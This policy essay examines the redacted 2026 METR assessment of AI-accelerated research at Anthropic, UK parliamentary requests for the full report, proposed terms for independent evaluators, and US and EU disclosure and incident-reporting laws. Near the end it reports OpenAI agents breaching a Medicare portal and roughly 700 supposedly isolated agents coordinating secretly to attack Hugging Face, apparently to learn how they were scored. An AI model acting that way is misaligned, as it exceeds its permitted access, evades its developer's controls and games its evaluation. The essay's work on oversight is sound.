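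The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic's best estimate was below two and the company expected the true figure to be lower still. METR's later findings do not clearly contradict it, since Anthropic was describing how much AI sped up its research, whereas METR's factor of two covers every cause of faster improvement. If the rate of improvement has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without that help would be about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. This arithmetic is rough, because METR's range is wide and AI was already giving some help in the earlier period.

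Even so, the public sentence left out how close AI had come to doubling the speed of research. Estimates of 1.2 and 1.97 are both "not yet" two, but someone who believed the second would prepare for much faster change. The sentence also left out Anthropic's doubt. The public learned that AI had not doubled the speed of research, although METR learned that it plausibly had. The "below 50%" answers in Anthropic's February survey similarly gave only an upper limit.

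The lost detail mattered for Anthropic's own safety policy. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. An early warning is useful only if people hear it before the risk is high, so even a possible crossing is important news. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November. On Cotra's reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

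Anthropic could have redacted the private wording and the figure of 1.97 from METR's review, but it evidently let both through, so by November it accepted that the public could see them. A competitor would probably have gained little from them in August, because they show roughly how much faster Anthropic was working but not how it achieved this. At most, they might have persuaded a rival to invest more in AI assistance, but Anthropic was already saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster.

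Other published figures narrowed the range somewhat. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. A reader who combined this with the August report might have guessed that the true figure was between 1.5 and 2. But the two documents covered different dates, and readers should not have to piece together an estimate that the company had already written down.

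### The committee's first request

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. The committee had opened an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance in September, and in October it had questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Faisal, Byrne asked for the unredacted report and Anthropic's basis for each redaction. The committee would accept the missing material in another form if Anthropic preferred. Byrne gave the company until 4 December.

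Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, replied that day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) says that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and calls the findings serious. But Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the omitted information, because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

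White gave one reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each of them. A US court deciding whether to seal a record would also normally expect a more specific explanation. Explaining each redaction need not have revealed the redacted text. Anthropic had already given a short reason for each redaction in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the public some reassurance, since the company has seen all the evidence. But it is weaker than an admission against the company's interest. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, and a finding that its models are improving twice as fast may attract investors as well as worry governments. The agreement is also only broad, so the public can't tell which of METR's estimates Anthropic would dispute.

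White pointed to Anthropic's response to the problem, noting that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down and had just published five principles for legislation. One of the five is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep humans involved in AI development. But lawmakers could not enforce that limit unless somebody outside the companies could measure how fast the self-improvement was happening. METR's assessment is one of the first serious attempts to do that, and Anthropic was asking lawmakers to act on it without seeing most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Amodei has also proposed limits on what companies may redact.

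### The request for a confidential copy

Byrne replied within hours. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there is a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". The committee had to scrutinise AI developments and needed evidence to judge the risks facing the country, Byrne wrote. Byrne also thought that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. In the letter, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, a deadline that had not passed as of 5 December.

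The second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave. White explains in the letter why competitors should not have the information, but a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. If the committee kept the report private, no other developer would learn anything from it. After reading it, members could ask Anthropic and METR informed questions and tell the public whether they found the evidence for METR's conclusions convincing, much as METR has done with Anthropic's redactions.

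Anthropic could reply that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians may come under pressure to publish something that alarms them. Few members of a committee that covers business, science and trade could interpret measurements of AI training without expert help, which would mean more readers. Agreeing to this request would also make it harder for Anthropic to refuse the same request from other legislatures. These worries are reasonable, but they mostly concern how to share the material. The committee could read it in a secure room or begin with a version that left out the most sensitive techniques. White offered neither option in the letter and did not explain why a confidential arrangement would fail.

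Byrne's second letter tries to persuade Anthropic to produce the report and cites no power to compel it. Commons select committees can formally order people to produce papers, but they depend on the House as a whole to act against anyone who refuses. Enforcing an order would be harder still against a company whose headquarters and records are in San Francisco. The US Congress is better placed to compel Anthropic. Mowshowitz urges Congress to obtain the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to hand over documents.

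The UK AI Security Institute might be a more suitable first reader than the committee, because it has technical staff who already test frontier models. White's letter says that Anthropic greatly values its work with the institute on model safety and security, but does not offer to show the institute the report. However, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

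## Proposed terms for publishing evaluators' findings

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's heavily redacted assessment, says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to see that material and then "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. In November the public got METR's conclusions but little of its best evidence. How much of each is published depends largely on the terms that an evaluator and a developer agree on beforehand, and several people and organisations proposed better terms during 2026.

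*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, is the broadest proposal. On 14 October, METR published its approach to working with AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limits on redaction in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, listed minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside companies. All of these proposals depend on developers agreeing to them. The table compares Charnock and colleagues' recommendations with the terms METR worked under in 2026.

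| Question | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | METR's terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text? | The evaluator | METR, for the four-company report and the November assessment; Anthropic and OpenAI had to approve some other texts |
| What may the developer remove? | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Any non-public information |
| When does a report appear? | At least every quarter | At the end of each project |
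| Can the developer stop publication? | No | Anthropic could in the spring but not in November; companies could leave the four-company project silently |
| Who hears of serious unresolved findings? | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | METR's report on its March work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure |
| Who settles a dispute over a redaction? | Nobody named | The developer |

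### Control of the text

The proposals agree that the evaluator should write the report. Charnock and colleagues, citing the AI Evaluator Forum, want evaluators to keep full editorial control. The developer may correct factual errors and ask for redactions, but may not rewrite a conclusion. Evaluators can also soften their own conclusions to please a client, so under the Forum's conditions they should disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and refuse any payment or other reward that depends on their findings. Charnock and colleagues would add a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing and reporting within agreed limits.

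Anthropic has similar criteria, including that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR uses company-provided access and tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An organisation that would struggle to do its other work without that access arguably depends on the companies, even though neither pays the other.

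### What the developer may remove

Under Amodei's limits, as Charnock and colleagues describe them, a developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similarly narrow right to redact.

Companies have so far had a much wider right to redact. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Anthropic had the same right over the November assessment. METR began that assessment in August, before Amodei's essay appeared, so the parties may have settled their terms too early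 to take the essay into account.

Amodei's limits would probably have changed little in November, because Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could accelerate other developers, would almost always count as commercial sensitivity. The protection for unfavourable findings is also weaker than it sounds, because a developer needs only one other reason to redact them, and there often is one. For example, a gap in the company's monitoring is security-sensitive as well as embarrassing, and a finding that staff skipped a safety test to meet a launch date may reveal that date.

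An evaluator can rarely prove why a developer wanted something removed, but can easily tell whether a redaction has removed a conclusion. A rule that protected conclusions whatever the reason for the redaction would therefore be easier to enforce than one based on the developer's motive. It would need an exception for the rare conclusion that is dangerous to publish, such as that a particular safeguard doesn't work and hasn't been fixed.

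News coverage of METR's October arrangement with Anthropic shows why the distinction between blocking a report and redacting it matters. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, but redacting a report is closer to blocking it when the redacted part is the finding itself.

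In November, METR could at least warn readers that the redactions mattered. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the right to make such warnings, and suggest that evaluators could also publish unresolved disagreements next to the findings. A company then loses some credibility with each important redaction, which may discourage trivial ones. But METR's warning did not prevent heavy redaction, so letting evaluators disclose that redactions matter is a poor substitute for limiting what companies can redact.

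### Deadlines and withdrawal

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter, listing any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company would publish a separate response, explaining which recommendations it will adopt, how and when, and why it rejects the others. The company would have a limited time to check each report, but Charnock and colleagues do not suggest a number of days. Companies had a week or two to check METR's Frontier Risk Report and its November assessment.

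Findings about AI companies go out of date quickly. METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report covered models from mid-July. A quarterly deadline would make it harder for an argument over redactions to delay a report that long.

Regular reports would also let evaluators publish older material once it had become harmless. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) suggests a similar delay for one type of information, how an internal model relates to the developer's public ones. The developer could tell auditors and regulators at once, and everyone else a little later.

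However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* does not propose an expiry date for redactions, and some of the security measures it discusses could make them permanent. If the agreement requires evaluators to delete their notes, they may be unable to return to the evidence after the reason for secrecy has gone. Charnock and colleagues also mention placing the notes in escrow with a third party, which would avoid this problem.

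Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which readers would at least learn that a company had blocked the findings, unlike the silent exit in METR's four-company project. But they treat the clause as a concession that might attract reluctant developers, and they call for a guarantee that developers cannot block publication. Even with that guarantee, a company that disliked one quarter's report could end the arrangement before the next.

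### Serious findings that the developer does not fix

Publishing a dangerous problem may not get it fixed, and some problems are too dangerous to publish before they are fixed. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to share their findings with a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the response. If that person did not deal with a serious concern, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

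In exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The agreement would name the body in advance and specify what the evaluator must still redact. Charnock and colleagues would add this provision after the starting terms, because developers may not volunteer for an assessment that could involve a regulator.

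This route probably would not have helped the UK committee that asked for METR's November report. Faster research at Anthropic is worrying, but it is not clearly illegal or an imminent threat, and an agreement would more likely name a regulator than a parliamentary committee. An individual evaluator might go to the authorities as a whistleblower, and Charnock and colleagues want agreements to preserve any legal right to do so.

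### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

An evaluator could follow all these procedures and still publish little more than its conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that third-party investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

The argument is based on how immature the science is. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Auditors can't certify that a company meets a standard until a standard exists, so for now Cotra thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence, and other scientists should be able to read it and form their own views. METR has since proposed working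 with developers on questions of this kind, such as whether their internal agents could get away with serious harm and whether training hides evidence of worse behaviour.

Cotra expects companies to learn from one another if evaluators publish more. To agree on standards, companies need enough detail to try each other's methods on their own systems. Social and legal obstacles make it hard to share that detail privately with a competitor, so companies mostly learn from what others publish. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical help with monitoring or alignment training but rarely find enough detail.

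Public evidence would also let outside scientists help set the standards, which a private exchange between companies would not. A catastrophe would harm these scientists too, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from faster development. Cotra therefore thinks their involvement would lead to a very different balance between safety and speed.

Publishing the evidence would also let readers judge the evaluators. Outsiders would struggle to tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one if they saw only the verdict. Publication would partly address the concern in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would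 satisfy the independence rules for accountants. Readers who could see the evidence would have less need to trust METR's impartiality, although they would still depend on its choice of what to investigate.

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will redact intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as someone who worked on it.

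The case for letting companies learn from one another is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Copying Anthropic's monitoring would make a rival safer, but a rival that learned how Anthropic sped up its research could use the same methods to speed up its own, which was the danger Anthropic cited in November. Some safety information is also risky to publish. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues point out that general methods for training a model to behave well seldom expose a specific weakness, whereas details of the safeguards that catch bad behaviour could help someone evade them. Cotra's argument therefore supports publishing alignment methods, and weaknesses that the developer has fixed, much more clearly than publishing what METR had to leave out in November.

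### What confidentiality might buy

People may be more open with a reviewer who will not publish what they reveal. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. They argue that confidentiality protects the company's reputation and may make managers and employees less averse to reviewers, which can lead to more open and collaborative reviews. Charnock and colleagues repeat this argument in their April 2026 paper on internal deployments. They add that pressure to publish could discourage a developer from examining its own practices too closely, in case it finds something it would have to disclose.

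Both effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Homewood and colleagues cite no study for the claim about openness, and the April paper cites Homewood and colleagues. The worry about self-examination applies mainly to a company's own risk reports. An embedded evaluator who can choose what to test may find the problem anyway.

Homewood and colleagues give examples of industries that keep reviews confidential. The World Association of Nuclear Operators does not publish its reviews of power plants, though a plant may announce that one took place. Technology companies advertise that they have passed SOC 2, a security audit, but show the report only to people who sign an NDA. These examples show that confidential review is workable, but they don't show that publication would have made people less frank.

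Confidential reviewers in those industries also have support that frontier AI mostly lacks. In the United States, at least two government inspectors are stationed at each nuclear plant, so the association's reviews only have to supplement public oversight. A customer who sees a SOC 2 certificate can look up the criteria behind it, but Cotra argues that nobody has written adequate criteria for the risk of losing control of AI.

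Since 2023, METR has gained deeper access and more freedom to publish, and four companies joined the Frontier Risk Report without any right to approve the text. Developers evidently don't always need a veto before they grant access. But the four companies kept broad redaction rights, and nobody knows how much they would have shared under narrower ones, or how many other companies stayed away.

Cotra's evidence is mostly personal experience, from conversations with company researchers and METR's work at OpenAI. METR's reviews give some firmer examples of why detail matters. For example, Anthropic's summary of its staff survey sounded much more reassuring than the survey itself, and readers learned this only because METR described the questions.

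Evaluators can often protect employees who fear blame by keeping them anonymous while still publishing the problems they revealed. But a company that fears bad publicity wants the problem itself kept quiet. The April paper suggests confidential review for developers who are reluctant to reveal inadequate internal processes, yet those are the developers that customers and governments most need to know about. A legal duty to accept audits would make it harder for companies to demand secrecy in return for access, but it would not make their employees more candid.

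Neither paper recommends complete secrecy. Homewood and colleagues' most comprehensive option combines a public summary with detailed results for selected recipients, and the April paper recommends much the same. A summary works fairly well for showing whether a company kept a specific promise, but less well when experts disagree about what the evidence means, as they do about how fast AI is automating AI research.

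### Nobody outside the company can overrule a redaction

When an evaluator and a developer disagree about whether a passage is commercially sensitive, the developer's view prevails under METR's terms with Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues give the evaluator editorial control and the developer a narrow right to redact, but do not say who decides whether a passage falls within that right. The developer could widen the right as it chose if it made that decision, but could only request redactions if the evaluator did. It is also unclear who would decide whether a passage falls within Amodei's categories. Publishing the disagreement would let readers know that the evaluator objected, but they still could not read the passage.

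Escalating the dispute does not solve this either. A board could order managers to restore a passage, but it has a duty to the company that wants the passage removed. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, a government body might read a largely unredacted report, but they do not suggest that this body could publish the disputed parts.

An outside arbiter could settle such disputes. The parties could choose someone with the necessary technical knowledge before the assessment began, and refer only redactions that the evaluator considered important to a conclusion. The arbiter would read the passage in confidence and could choose a compromise between publication and removal, such as a range in place of an exact figure, or a date for later release. The main drawback is that a company that might lose these disputes has a reason to show the evaluator less.

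Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A voluntary arbiter would have much the same weakness. A contract could bind Anthropic to the arbiter's decisions about evidence METR had already collected, but Anthropic could still decline to host the next assessment.

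## What AI laws require companies to publish, report or withhold

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to disclose some information about how they test their models. None of these laws requires developers to publish an outside evaluator's full findings. Illinois comes closest, by requiring developers to publish a redacted copy of a yearly audit report starting in 2028.

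### Which laws are in force

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state is still hiring people to run it. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

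Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have another year before they must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

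The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It places its heaviest duties on the most advanced ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way for developers to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules against new models from 2026 and existing ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

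| Law | What the developer publishes | What goes only to an authority | Grounds for redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |
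| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents | Protecting safety and security measures; sensitive commercial information |

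### What the public learns about an evaluation

The three state laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A model trained with less computation falls outside the laws, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and recommend changes.

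When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

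No state requires an outsider to test a model before release. A developer has to describe its approach to using third parties, but it could apparently answer that it uses very few. It doesn't have to name its evaluators, publish their reports or let them publish anything. A developer could truthfully report that METR had tested a model while an NDA stopped METR from revealing what it found.

A system card can satisfy the duty if it contains the required summaries. The leading companies were already publishing these cards, so the laws mostly keep companies from later reporting less than a set minimum. That is useful, given the evidence that reporting had become less consistent, but it would have added little to METR's published evaluations.

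The public learns even less about models that a company uses only internally. The duty to publish begins when the developer makes a model available for others to use, which does not include sharing it with an evaluator. For internal use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

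California considered making these assessments public, but a California Legislature analysis lists a change to confidential summaries among the bill's amendments. In the final text, the Legislature explained that such documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a description of an unfixed gap in monitoring, but a poor one to withhold the conclusion that the gap has been fixed or that the overall risk is low. The exemption nevertheless covers the whole summary.

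Companies also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This rule could apply to a misleading summary even when the developer has redacted nothing. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably have protected Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, because it matched the company's best estimate.

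### California's redaction clause

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents the law requires it to publish, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer cannot redact information merely because it is embarrassing or might lead to lawsuits. It can redact commercially sensitive information only if that information is a trade secret or fits one of the other grounds, so SB 53 is stricter on this point than the limits Amodei proposed for evaluators' reports. METR's contracts, by contrast, let companies remove almost anything that was not already public.

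The law does not define "necessary". On a natural reading, a developer should not delete a figure if giving a range would protect the secret. Public safety is the ground that can be read most broadly. Anthropic argued in November that disclosing the missing evidence could speed up other developers. That argument could fall under public safety as well as trade secrets, and a company could make a similar one about many facts concerning a powerful model.

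A developer that redacts information must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. This presumably means the kind of information removed and the reason for removing it. "Growth in training compute between two models, removed as a trade secret" would give readers both. "Intellectual property protection", the label on four passages in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, gives the reason but little about the content. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so companies will probably use short labels until someone objects.

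The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves the evidence in case the state investigates. After five years, many of the technical details will probably have lost their value to competitors. But the clause doesn't require the developer to publish the redacted text even when the reason for secrecy has gone, and it gives nobody a routine right to read it.

SB 53 doesn't require anything like METR's redaction summaries, so readers may know that a redacted passage contained a trade secret but can't tell whether the developer's case depends on that passage.

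Developers can also avoid the clause by leaving facts out of their risk assessment summaries, which are all the law requires them to publish about those assessments. The clause does not require them to mark or explain such an omission, or to keep the omitted information. For example, SB 53 would not clearly have required Anthropic to include the wording of its staff survey in the February report.

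A further gap, which matters more for outside evaluations, is that the clause covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the law. METR published the November assessment itself, so Anthropic needed only a contractual right to redact it and did not have to give the public the explanation of each redaction that Byrne later requested. SB 53 puts tighter limits on what Anthropic can cut from its own safety documents than on what it can cut from an independent report about the company.

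### Who can challenge a redaction

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The attorney general could probably sue over unjustified redactions, because a document that contains them is arguably not the "compliant document" that the law requires. Evaluators, journalists and customers can complain to the attorney general. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws.

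The attorney general starts with the same redacted document as everyone else, and would probably need the full text or a tip from an employee to know whether a redaction was necessary. In a lawsuit, the state would normally have to prove the violation. The developer has much better information, but would not have to justify its redactions until the state sued.

The penalty is also small. For a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the leading developers earn far more. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. All three laws provide for a fine, but none expressly provides for an order to restore the missing passage.

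New York could improve on this without a new statute. Its oversight office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could propose that developers state whether each redaction affects a conclusion.

### Illinois's yearly audit

From 2028, Illinois law will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and publication. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law.

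In Illinois, the rules that the outside auditor checks include the limits on redaction, so the auditor should be able to examine whether each redaction was necessary. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material departure from the rules and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. This gives Illinois a regular outside check that California lacks. The auditor cannot overrule a redaction, but an adverse finding would give the attorney general a reason to investigate.

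Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions", which the developer makes itself. The developer may also require the auditor to keep information confidential, work on the company's premises and take no copies or notes. If a developer wrongly removed a criticism of its redactions from this year's report, readers might not find out until next year's auditor noticed.

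The state doesn't automatically see more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the law gives them access on request to a version that is also "with redactions". The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

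The audit is also narrow in scope. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak framework. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal much about how it manages risk, but nobody has to repeat its dangerous-capability tests or decide whether its models are safe. A clean audit would not answer most of the questions METR investigated in 2026.

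An earlier draft of California's SB 53 had a similar requirement. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, it required yearly audits starting in 2030, with the delay meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement.

### More for the regulator in Europe

The EU Code goes further on testing than the state laws do. A developer that signs it must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It is exempt if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or that it looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

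The developer then gives the AI Office a model report, which sets out the risks, evaluations and safeguards. The report should include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators should keep control over publishing their own findings. An NDA could therefore keep an evaluator's report even from the regulator. But the NDA usually protects the developer, so the developer could normally consent to sharing the report.

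The AI Office is in a better position than the Illinois authorities because it should receive the developer's own model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, with a high-level description of the results and safeguards, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers may leave out "sensitive commercial information", which is a broader category than trade secrets, and material that would undermine their safeguards. Unlike California's law, the Code doesn't require them to explain each redaction.

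Article 78 of the AI Act restricts what officials can pass on. The Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act must protect the confidential business information and trade secrets they receive, including source code. They must also protect security interests and the integrity of inspections and investigations. The article does not stop developers from publishing their own results or entitle them to withhold information from the AI Office.

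Europe has mostly chosen confidential disclosure, with a short public summary. This works well if the AI Office has enough specialists to understand the reports and is willing to act on them. It is much less useful to the outside scientists whom Cotra wants to involve in setting standards, because they cannot test a developer's argument from a summary alone.

### Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents

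The laws require less public disclosure about incidents than about evaluations. Companies report incidents to an authority, and the public may never see the reports. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 show how long outsiders can wait for information and how few incidents the reporting rules cover.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

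In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

| 2026 | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches the portal | |
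| July | The Australian government does not know | OpenAI's agents break in; METR and Redwood Research begin to investigate |
| August | The government still does not know | METR publishes its findings |
| September | The government learns of the breach | |
| November | | California sues OpenAI over the attack |

The government learned of the Medicare breach at least nine weeks after it happened. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code's deadlines vary by type of harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

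The state laws would probably not have required a report about Medicare, even though their deadlines are much shorter than the nine-week wait. An incident counts if a catastrophic risk has resulted in harm, or if someone has died or been injured because a developer lost control of a model or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at someone else's portal with minor effects does not clearly meet any of these tests.

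The Hugging Face incident is a closer case. Agents that secretly coordinate when they are supposed to be isolated may well be deceiving their developer to get round its controls. The definition excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and seems to have been surprised by their unsanctioned cooperation. The state would still have to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could argue in good faith that it did not.

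The public would have learned almost nothing even from a timely report. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the model was in internal use. The report is exempt from public records law, and from 2027 the California office that receives these reports will publish only anonymised totals and similar information once a year. OpenAI allowed METR to give its account of the Hugging Face break-in under a voluntary agreement, and the public learned far more from that account than it would have under SB 53.

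There is a good case for some initial secrecy. A detailed report could help other attackers before the victim has secured its systems, and companies may report doubtful cases more readily if the reports will not make the news. Neither argument justifies withholding the information from the victim, who needs it most urgently, yet none of the state laws requires the developer to notify the victim.

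A report in California would not necessarily have reached Australia either. The state may send incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. New York's office will be able to share reports with other governmental entities more generally. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing financial regulators' platform as a secure channel between states. This would help US regulators share the information, but a foreign victim would still be warned only if the company or an official chose to pass it on.

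### Employees and evaluators who report a danger

An employee may know that a redaction hides a danger even if the attorney general does not. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting such dangers, and from retaliating if they do. It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

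SB 53 protects an employee who reports a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect an employee who gives the same information to a newspaper. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee's report to the state is also exempt from public records law, so the public benefits only if an official acts on it.

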